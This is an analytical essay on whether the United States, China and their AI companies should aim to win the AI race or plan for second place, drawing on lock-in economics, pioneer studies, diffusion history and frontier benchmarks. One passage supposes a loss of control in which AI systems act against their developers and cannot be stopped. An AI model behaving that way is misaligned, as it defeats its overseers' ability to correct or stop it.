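# Whether rivals in AI development should aim to win or prepare to finish second

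## What are the rivals racing for, and what counts as winning?

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to gain the most from it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, the United States and China, and sees no meaningful regulation of either. The two are hard to separate because a country's standing depends largely on what its companies build. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) cites foreign policy analysts who say both governments see the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic power. But "winning" can mean several things, and the case for preparing to finish second depends on which is at stake.

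The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes it as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has more contenders. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others maintain their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks it possible that no single Chinese company will ever overtake the American leaders on every measure, and that different firms will instead lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video generation.

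As of December 2026, the best American models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) puts the lag at around six months, as did Volz and Metz in September. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks models on a single index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on copying may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

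By other measures, the lead looks smaller. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. But models with similar scores can still differ widely on hard tasks. When American and British government testers examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, it failed every task in one hacking test that required full control of the target program, while leading American models succeeded on an average of 20 out of 41. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported these results in *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), along with a comment from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, that the American lead is even larger if unreleased models are counted.

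### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Writers on the race do not always keep the two distinct. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the defence analysts Kahl and Mitre describe AGI as a system that could outthink the smartest humans, which is close to superintelligence. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman adds that AGI improves itself, and asks how anyone would know it had arrived, since models improve gradually. Without a clear threshold, two rivals could each believe they had reached AGI first.

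Racing means developing AI mainly to arrive before rivals, and accepting less caution to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines it similarly, as rapid development and deployment for strategic or economic advantage, at a higher risk of releasing unsafe systems. A developer can therefore race hard from far behind, or take the lead without racing if it doesn't cut back on caution.

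A contest is winner-take-all if the first to arrive gets nearly all the value and the second almost none. Most contests fall short of that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a winner's advantage, W, that runs from 0, where the winner is no better off than the runner-up, to 1, which is winner-take-all. If a safe victory is worth 1, a safe second place is worth 1 − W, so the runner-up keeps 0.3 when W is 0.7.

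In Roussel and colleagues' model, W depends on how hostile the two states are, how far the technology's benefits spill over to the loser, and how quickly a lead turns into military power. At least one of these factors, hostility, is political, so the same technology could bring a mild defeat or a crushing one, depending on how the winner behaves. The model also allows for a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. Both states suffer in that case, whichever one built the system.

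### What a winner could win

The biggest prize is reaching AGI or superintelligence first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the argument that whoever gets there first gains a permanent strategic advantage, so the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible and deny chips to the rival. In its strongest form, the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Froman is unconvinced. If both countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart, he asks, what is supposed to happen in those six months that puts the winner in a categorically different position?

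Market share is a more ordinary prize, which companies as well as countries can win without building AGI. By Sacks's test, which Kahl and Mitre quote, America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software on which AI services run, and losing if 80 percent uses China's.

Military superiority depends on armed forces as much as on laboratories. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy them slowly, so a country could have the world's best AI while a rival has better AI in its weapons. A country with the best AI could also trail in diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. By Froman's figures, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories about 34,000. The last prize is setting the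 standards, the technical rules and interfaces that others build to. Chris Lehane of OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind when he told an audience that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", as Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark*.

A rival can be first on one of these and second on another, as the United States was in the summer of 2026. Its models were the most capable, but many companies preferred cheaper Chinese ones, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). By September, models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent held the top three places by volume of text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. *China vs US* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, reported this ranking and put the US share of the world's AI computing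 power at nearly three-quarters and China's at a little over 14 percent.

Price accounts for much of the difference. Baker notes that Chinese models often cost less than a tenth as much as the American leaders. Most are also open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and a company can use one without sending its data to China. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and its figures measure text processed, not revenue. Sacks prefers to judge the market by the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he argues that Kimi K3's price advantage shrinks when one counts the extra text it generates to do a job. So even market share has different leaders depending on whether it is measured by use or revenue.

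### Races with and without a finish line

In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch divide races into definite and indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a clear finish line, who led at the halfway mark doesn't matter, and the result is permanent. They also class settling the Moon as definite, because dislodging the first colony would be very costly for a rival.

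An indefinite race has no finish line, so runners compete for position along the way, and one who falls behind can recover. The essay's example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain unveiled HMS Dreadnought, a battleship faster and far more heavily armed than its peers, and Germany responded by building dreadnoughts of its own. Neither side ever won for good. An editor's note in the essay adds that the navies of the time had underinvested in submarines, so they were partly competing over the wrong ships.

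Prasad and Welch argue that the United States cannot accept second place in AI, even though they regard the race as indefinite. They think it has to stay ahead all the time because even a brief Chinese lead could tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. They also warn that the first country to build economically transformative AI might see its economy pull away exponentially. This second argument is hard to reconcile with their classification, because a gap that keeps growing is a loss that nobody can reverse, and they say irreversible loss marks a definite race.

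Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, draws a different conclusion from the lack of a finish line. In a passage the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang sees no "shiny medal for first place" and prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes spreading the technology through society as well as building good models. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

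Kahl and Mitre keep the word but split the thing into five races that the two countries are running at once.

| Race | What is at stake | Kahl and Mitre on the American position |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate | Reaching AGI first | A narrow and fragile lead, with Chinese models months behind |
| To bring AI into national security | A military and intelligence advantage | Slow procurement and a resistant culture; China moves civilian technology into its forces more easily |
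| To bring AI into the economy | Higher productivity in factories, logistics, health care and finance | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing |
| To build the global tech stack | The chips, data centres and standards that other countries use | Investment favours wealthy partners and leaves an opening for China in poorer countries |
| To the bottom | Nothing worth having | Both countries feel tempted to cut corners on safety |

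The race to the bottom is the only one of the five that a country does best to stay out of, and Kahl and Mitre want Washington to cooperate narrowly with Beijing on it. In the other four, they fear that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest.

Those who believe the AI race has a finish line can reply that the five races are separate only as long as AI remains a tool that people must fit into armies and factories. A superintelligence might design the weapons, run the factories and write the standards, in which case the race to innovate would decide the other four. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first will prove decisive, because they think frontier models are becoming more accessible and victory will go to whoever uses them best. Most disagreement about second place is about whether being first would be decisive.

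### Aiming to win, and planning for second

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The official *AI Action Plan* website lists the strategy's three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan also compares the contest to the space race, which it says the United States won. According to Axios, that race was less conclusive, because the Soviet Union reached space first, the United States reached the Moon first, and both then gave up further human exploration for decades.

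In *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, Kahl interprets the strategy as a bet on a single finish line and a single winner. That is partly fair, because the word "dominance" suggests that finishing second would hardly count as success. But the White House tied victory to the size of an ecosystem, which is closer to Sacks's 80 percent than to the invention of AGI, and a country can gain or lose that kind of lead year by year.

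A month before the strategy appeared, two experts argued in Foreign Affairs (2025) that Washington should keep trying to finish first but plan for finishing second. They did not dispute that winning is better, but they pointed out that the American lead on most benchmarks had fallen from double-digit percentage points at the end of 2023 to single digits a year later, that Chinese firms were getting around the chip controls, and that cuts to federal research could slow the United States further. In their view, the worst outcome would be a stronger China and an American industry that could not build on Chinese models when it needed to. They therefore proposed measures such as making it easy to switch from one model to another. Eighteen months later, the United States still leads in capability. The milder outcome they raised, in which Chinese models are as popular worldwide as American ones,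 looks closer, at least among developers who use OpenRouter.

The White House is right to put everything into winning if second place is worth very little however the loser prepares, a lead lasts, and planning for second place would take real effort away from winning. The Foreign Affairs position requires that there be a serious chance of losing and that preparation can improve second place. It can hold even if the winner's advantage is large.

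This example of the trade-off uses invented numbers and leaves out any catastrophe that the race itself might cause. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of finishing first, and first place is worth 1 and second place 0.3, a winner's advantage of 0.7. If preparation would raise the value of second place to 0.4, it is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than about 3 percentage points. For a country 99% sure of victory, the limit is less than a fifth of a point. If preparation can't improve second place at all, it isn't worth any reduction in the chance of winning.

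## Does being first bring a lasting economic lead?

A company that opens a new market has it to itself for a while. Once rivals arrive, its lead depends on whether its early customers have given it something that newcomers can't easily match.

Economies of scale are one advantage that could help an early leader stay ahead. A developer pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over everyone who uses it, so the firm with the most customers can afford to charge the least. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with telephones. Switching costs are whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to retrain staff or rewrite software. A firm that can watch people use its product also learns where the product fails, which helps the firm improve the next version.

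Railway track shows how long an early choice can last. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson knew that width from the mines and kept it for his railways. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, but a new line gains more from matching neighbouring lines than from having the ideal width. More than half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's gauge.

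### Arthur's model of lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how small early events can decide a contest between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, from two groups of equal size. Each buys once and keeps what they bought.

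Suppose that group one values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and that group two values A at 8 and B at 10. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If A wins the first few buyers, the choices facing the next one look like this:

| Earlier adopters | Value to a group one buyer | Value to a group two buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 |
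| A has 1, B has 0 | A 11, B 8 | A 9, B 10 |
| A has 2, B has 0 | A 12, B 8 | A 10, B 10 |
| A has 3, B has 0 | A 13, B 8 | A 11, B 10 |

Only the size of the lead matters. If A has *a* adopters and B has *b*, a buyer in group two gets 8 + *a* from A and 10 + *b* from B, so they prefer A whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 2. Group one already prefers A. Once A leads by more than 2, everyone chooses it and each new buyer adds to its lead, so B never gets another customer. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 2 ahead.

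Until one side passes that threshold, people buy according to taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. (This assumes that a buyer with no preference, as in the third row, sticks with the group's original favourite.) Such a count always passes any fixed limit eventually, so one technology is certain to take the market, but nobody can predict which. With these numbers, that takes nine buyers on average.

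In this model, if the first two buyers happen to choose A, its chance of taking the whole market rises from one half to five in six. But the size of that advantage depends on how strongly each adopter influences the next. In the version Puffert presents, it takes ten adopters to add 1 to a technology's payoff, so A has to lead by more than 20 before group two starts choosing it. Lock-in then takes 441 buyers on average, and a head start of two raises A's chance only to about 55%. Being first is therefore worth a lot only when customers care more about what others use than about their own preferences.

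Lock-in isn't inevitable even in Arthur's own work. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, also covers technologies that get worse as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once the best dam sites are gone. Buyers then move to whichever technology is behind, and the market splits. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of adoption eventually level off.

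The winner may not be the better technology. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be the better choice for everyone after the first 30 adopters, but the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and picks A, as does every later buyer. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that if somebody owns B and can see how good it will become, the owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that in the historical cases people usually couldn't see that far ahead.

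Both sides are partly right about AI. Companies own their technology and can sell below cost to win customers, which makes an early lead easier to overturn than in Arthur's model. But neither the companies nor their investors know which products will be worth the subsidy.

### How well AI fits the model

Economies of scale are strongest at the frontier. Large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. Few companies can raise that much, and Chatham House counts access to investment and infrastructure among the main barriers to smaller countries catching up. But investors are becoming more sceptical that the spending will pay off, so reaching the frontier first doesn't guarantee a profit.

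Entry is far cheaper just behind the frontier, because a newcomer can start from a model that somebody else has trained and pay only for the changes. The makers of Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, said they had trained an advanced coding model of their own, but Graylin recounts that they had adapted Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Other developers have built more than 180,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

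Every answer from an AI model takes computing power to produce, while copying an ordinary program takes almost none. When chips and electricity are scarce, a rush of customers can raise the leader's costs or force it to ration its service. In those periods, AI is a bit more like hydroelectric power, which has limited capacity, than a telephone network, which becomes more useful as more people join.

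Network effects seem weak for the models themselves. A person who asks a chatbot to check a contract gains nothing directly from the millions of other people who use it. Users do benefit indirectly, because developers write tools and guides for popular models, and the many variants of Alibaba's Qwen make it easier to find one that suits a particular job. This effect helps Alibaba less than it would help the owner of a closed product. Alibaba released the models openly to attract customers to its cloud computing business, and Graylin reports that the company is debating whether to keep distributing them freely or protect its revenue.

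Evidence on switching costs is mixed. On Cursor, the most used model changed nearly every month in 2025, and no developer held the lead for long. Turnover on the OpenRouter marketplace has also been quick. In April 2026 Graylin named models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi among the Chinese models that were surging, but by September none of these companies was in the top three. However, both services exist partly to make switching easy, and they attract people who like to switch. Their turnover is therefore weak evidence of how readily a bank would switch after spending a year fitting one model into its systems.

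The American armed forces are an extreme case of slow adoption. Approving a model for sensitive military work can take more than 12 months, and Graylin cites reports that planners of the recent operations in Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was 20 months old. With a customer like this, the first model approved has an advantage, but only until a rival gets the same approval. Some commercial customers may be similar. Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue from installing models on companies' own premises, where replacing a model takes more work than choosing another from a menu.

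The developer with the most users should learn the most from them, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users. But when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't track in detail what they do with it, and so may learn very little from even an enormously popular model. Rivals can also learn from a leader's models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The practice is common, and according to Graylin nearly all developers do it, including to competitors in their own country.

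Together, these mechanisms make a market with several leaders more likely than a monopoly. They also give some support to Graylin's view that AI models are becoming commodities, which buyers choose largely on price. But the best models can still do things that the cheap ones can't, so usually only last year's capabilities have become commodities.

The markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for AI models. Most Chinese models still run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Graylin estimates that China's own chips are one or two generations behind the best Western ones. Nvidia benefits from nearly all of the mechanisms. A company must spend heavily to design an advanced chip before it can sell any, and programmers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's software, which gives them a reason to keep using its chips. Cloud computing has similar economics,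 and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the world's rented computing power. A large company may be able to switch AI models within a cloud in an afternoon, but moving its data to another cloud is slow and expensive.

A lasting economic lead in AI may belong to the firms that supply AI developers. A country that expects to fall behind in models could reasonably worry more about access to chips and data centres, which it can't copy by downloading a file.

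### How pioneers have fared

Other industries have a longer record than AI. Most early research on market pioneers relied on two large business databases and found that the first firm into a market typically held about 30% of it. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected that this figure was too high, because the databases left out firms that had failed and relied on one person at each surviving firm to say when it had entered. In one database, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers.

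Golder and Tellis used accounts written while each market was forming. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and collected information from 450 articles and 125 books, covering about 500 brands in 50 categories. Memories of who came first can be misleading. For example, they quote magazine articles from the 1960s that described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the biggest chain of its kind, a description most readers would guess referred to McDonald's.

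Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer and trace its fate in 36 of the categories. By their count, 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning the pioneer no longer sold the product under the original brand. The average pioneer's market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, or 19% among survivors. Only four of the 36, or 11%, still led their markets. One was Crisco in vegetable shortening, the only pioneer whose lead they thought was clearly due to being first. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

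The firms that did well had usually entered after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis call the firm with the largest share during a market's first period of growth the "early leader". Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war markets. Only 8% of them failed, and 53% still led their markets. In mainframe computers, the delay was about two years. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the business by 1955.

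Golder and Tellis didn't get this result by choosing categories where pioneers did unusually badly. Two of their three samples should have favoured pioneers, because one came from a list of brands famous for leading their markets for 60 years and the other from products with well-known pioneers. Even in the sample of famous brands, 29% of pioneers failed.

The low failure rate among early leaders is weaker evidence for entering later than it seems, because a firm has to succeed to become an early leader. Showing that later entry is better would require comparing pioneers with all later entrants, including the many that never succeeded. Counting failures as well as successes, 66% of first entrants in American industrial goods survived at least ten years, compared with 48% of early followers.

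Which company counts as first also depends on where one market ends and another begins. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, nine years behind 3M's Thermofax. But Xerox's machine copied onto plain paper, and if that was a separate market, Xerox was the pioneer. Similarly, OpenAI was first to reach a mass market with a chatbot, but whoever first offers a dependable AI researcher or household robot may be opening a different market.

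Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, as they acknowledge. A pioneer that earned monopoly profits for five years and then closed could have been an excellent investment. They also did not separate the effect of entering early from the effects of good management, price or advertising.

A later paper, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, finds that pioneers have smaller market shares and fail more often in categories where newer entrants can use much better technology. They also do worse where buyers care more about quality than variety. Both conditions describe AI fairly well. A developer that starts today can use newer chips and several years of other people's published research.

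*First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects, which protect the leader in Arthur's model, shortened pioneers' survival on average. If a rival reaches the threshold before the pioneer, the same feedback can favor the rival. The pattern differed for more radical and technologically intense products, so the average may not apply to AI.

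The record as a whole suggests that pioneers lead for a few years but may not keep that lead. ChatGPT, which turned four in November 2026, has been on sale for less time than the median post-war pioneer in Golder and Tellis's study kept its lead, so its survival so far is weak evidence that AI is different.

### What scientists lose by coming second

Market studies have trouble separating the effect of being first from the effect of being good. Science offers a cleaner test, because two teams sometimes make the same discovery at nearly the same time. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies such cases in structural biology, where researchers work out the 3D shapes of proteins.

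Journals require these researchers to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner. Both teams had done the work by then, so any difference in their rewards came mostly from timing. Winning wasn't perfectly random, but it was hard to predict from a team's experience or prestige, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

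The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44% of the pair's total, so the contest was far from winner-take-all. The losing papers were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, which accounted for much of the difference in citations. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4%.

Hill and Stein then surveyed structural biologists. The 822 who took part expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, but the actual figure was about 3%. The question described an especially important project, so Hill and Stein also compared the answers with the most similar races in the archive. The chance of being scooped was higher in those races, at 8%, but the loss of citations was even smaller.

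If citations were all that mattered, the winner's advantage, W, would be about 0.2 in these races, but the scientists behaved as though it might be 0.6. People who overestimate W will race harder than the prize justifies. The mistake could persist because people remember a famous defeat more easily than a respectable second place.

Coming second also hurt scientists' later work, which got 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for newcomers. Credit depended on reputation too. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A company or country with a strong name and many existing customers may therefore lose little by coming second, while a less established one can win and still get less than half of the credit.

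Some teams were scooped before they had finished, which is closer to the position of an AI developer whose rival releases a model first. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped at the last moment. They often used the winner's structure to help solve their own, and many broadened their papers to explain what the protein does. They received 28% fewer citations than the winners. That figure excludes teams that gave up, so the true average loss was probably larger.

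Protein research favours runners-up in one respect, because a second team's structure confirms the first, which is useful to science. Customers don't buy a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answers. But an AI company that finishes second can offer a different product, whereas a protein has only one correct structure. Customers may also want a second supplier in case the first raises its prices. The study can't be used to estimate W for AI, but it shows that competitors who know their field well can badly misjudge W.

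### From firms to countries

A country can gain from a technology that its companies neither invented nor sell, as long as its factories, hospitals and offices use it well. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon".

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding drew a related distinction for the US Senate's intelligence committee between a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to spread innovations. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argues that assessments based only on the capacity to innovate give a misleading picture of a country's strength. Judged by its capacity to spread innovations, Ding said, China was far from being a science and technology superpower.

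The main support for the diffusion argument is historical. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had built their factories around a central steam engine, and they had to rearrange the work to get the full benefit of electricity. The countries with the best science also didn't always gain the most. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by spreading machine tools and mass production through many industries.

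Japan followed a similar path in the 1980s, when its companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs. Instead, American businesses made wider use of computers, and the US economy grew faster through the 1990s. Both cases show that leading in an important new industry isn't enough to secure a lasting economic advantage, but they can't prove that diffusion was decisive, because there are other explanations, including Germany's defeat in war and Japan's property crash.

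An invented example shows what the argument implies for AI. Suppose the best models raise output by 20% wherever people use them, and slightly older ones raise it by 18%. A country that uses the best models in a fifth of its economy gains 4%. A rival that uses the older models in two-fifths of its economy gains 7.2%. To match that without spreading its models further, the first country would need models that raise output by 36%.

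China's government seems to have made this bet. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to strengthen a wide range of industries with AI rather than to reach AGI. Chatham House thinks China and smaller countries are better placed to compete in spreading and applying AI than at the frontier. It adds that a fall in AI investment could shift attention towards cheaper open models. It is less certain whether China is ahead in diffusion. Robots are common in its factories, but Ding's warning was about its record across the whole economy.

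The most serious reply is that AI may differ from electricity because AI that does AI research could help build its successor, which would then do the next round of research faster. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the resulting prediction that China may lead in diffusion and its immediate benefits, but the United States leads in automating research, so the gap between them will soon widen quickly. ChinaTalk finds this reasonable, but adds that some Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI, through machines that learn by acting in the physical world.

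In the invented example, the leader's models might be worth 60% against the rival's 25%, instead of 20% against 18%. The rival's wider use of AI wouldn't make up the difference, so the leader would pull away even if its businesses were slow to adopt AI.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, disputes how soon a lead in AI would matter. Organisations have to change how they work before a new technology makes them stronger, and those changes take time to spread across an economy or an army. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, its main effects on national power could be ten or more years away, which would leave a follower plenty of time to respond.

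The two sides disagree mostly about whether faster research also means faster adoption. A laboratory could produce a much better model every month while hospitals were still negotiating contracts for last year's. The gap between countries' models would then widen long before it affected their incomes. But a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself, by rewriting a company's old software or redesigning its production line, or by running a new company that takes the slow one's customers. In that case, the decades electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to the pace of AI adoption.

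## Could the first to build superintelligence dominate everyone else?

Slow adoption protects a runner-up only if the leader has to wait for customers. Some advocates of racing think it wouldn't have to, because a developer could use its best AI to build better AI, and then to design weapons, without selling anything. They think this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in 2014 as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". Selling most of the world's AI, or even having the best army, would fall well short of that.

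### From a head start to dominance

The case for a winner-take-all race runs in four steps.

1. AI takes over AI research. Once a model can do the work of a skilled researcher, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night.
2. Progress speeds up. The copies build a better model, which does the next round of research faster.
3. A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability, because the leader gets further in each month.
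4. The leader turns the gap into wealth and new weapons, until no rival can resist it.

Researchers call the runaway version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how it might run through software, chip design and chip manufacturing. Software could improve fastest, since a developer can try a new algorithm on chips it already owns, while a factory takes years to build.

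Many AI experts take the possibility of a sudden speed-up seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### Six months at two speeds

Epoch AI's capability index combines scores from many tests. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A developer six months behind the leader is therefore about 7 points behind. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about 70 points.

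OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. A gap of 70 points would be larger than the roughly 48 points of progress between those two models.

The table shows how the gap would open. The leader starts at 174 and the follower at 167. The leader's research speeds up tenfold at month zero, and the follower's does the same only when its own models reach 174.

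| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 167 | 7 |
| 3 | 209 | 170.5 | 38.5 |
| 6 | 244 | 174 | 70 |
| 9 | 279 | 209 | 70 |
| 12 | 314 | 244 | 70 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. For people who believe the AI race has a finish line, this is the best answer to Froman's question about what six months could change.

The example assumes that nothing leaks from the leader to the follower, that the tenfold jump happens overnight, and that the follower can match it later. It also assumes that a point at 300 is worth as much as a point at 150. Nobody knows whether that's true, because no model has scored anywhere near 300.

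The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the follower has fewer chips and manages only half the leader's new pace, the gap reaches 105 points after a year and keeps growing. If instead the leader's burst runs out after 12 months because the easy discoveries are gone, the follower keeps speeding along the path the leader took and is back to 7 points behind by month 18. In that case, the leader has about a year to use its large lead.

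### Has the feedback loop started?

AI agents that write code are already crucial to building new models, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of the loop. In October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on such agents was soaring. But research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

Epoch's staff tested whether AI could replace them by giving six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". The experiment is only loosely relevant to an AI laboratory, because Epoch studies models rather than building them.

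The pace of frontier progress is more direct evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, a gain of 20 points compared with the usual 14. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that AI's contributions to research could be accelerating progress, but they caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. A pace 40% above trend is also far below ten times the trend. A much larger jump is still possible, though, because a self-reinforcing process also starts slowly.

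### The size of the American lead

The usual estimates of China's lag, six to eight months, are a poor guide to how much better the leading models are. In its April evaluation, CAISI also scored models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If the DeepSeek model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

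DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind, a smaller gap than CAISI's estimate, because the two used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some with private questions, which developers can't practise on. The two models scored 97% and 100% in a well-known mathematics contest. In a private test of rewriting software in a new programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

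The choice of test also explains much of the excitement over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on a ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites, where Kimi K3 beat every American model. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

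Hacking is more relevant than web design to a contest over military dominance. In a joint assessment by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and completed it in six or seven of ten.

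The same lead can look tiny when expressed as a percentage. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's April figure was 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures depend just as heavily on the choice of tests.

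Measuring a lag in months can also be misleading. Epoch AI found that in the first part of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, four months of progress should amount to less than 5 points. The figures are averages over a few large releases, so they may be noisy, but they fit the pattern in the worked example, where the same lag in months means a larger capability gap as progress speeds up.

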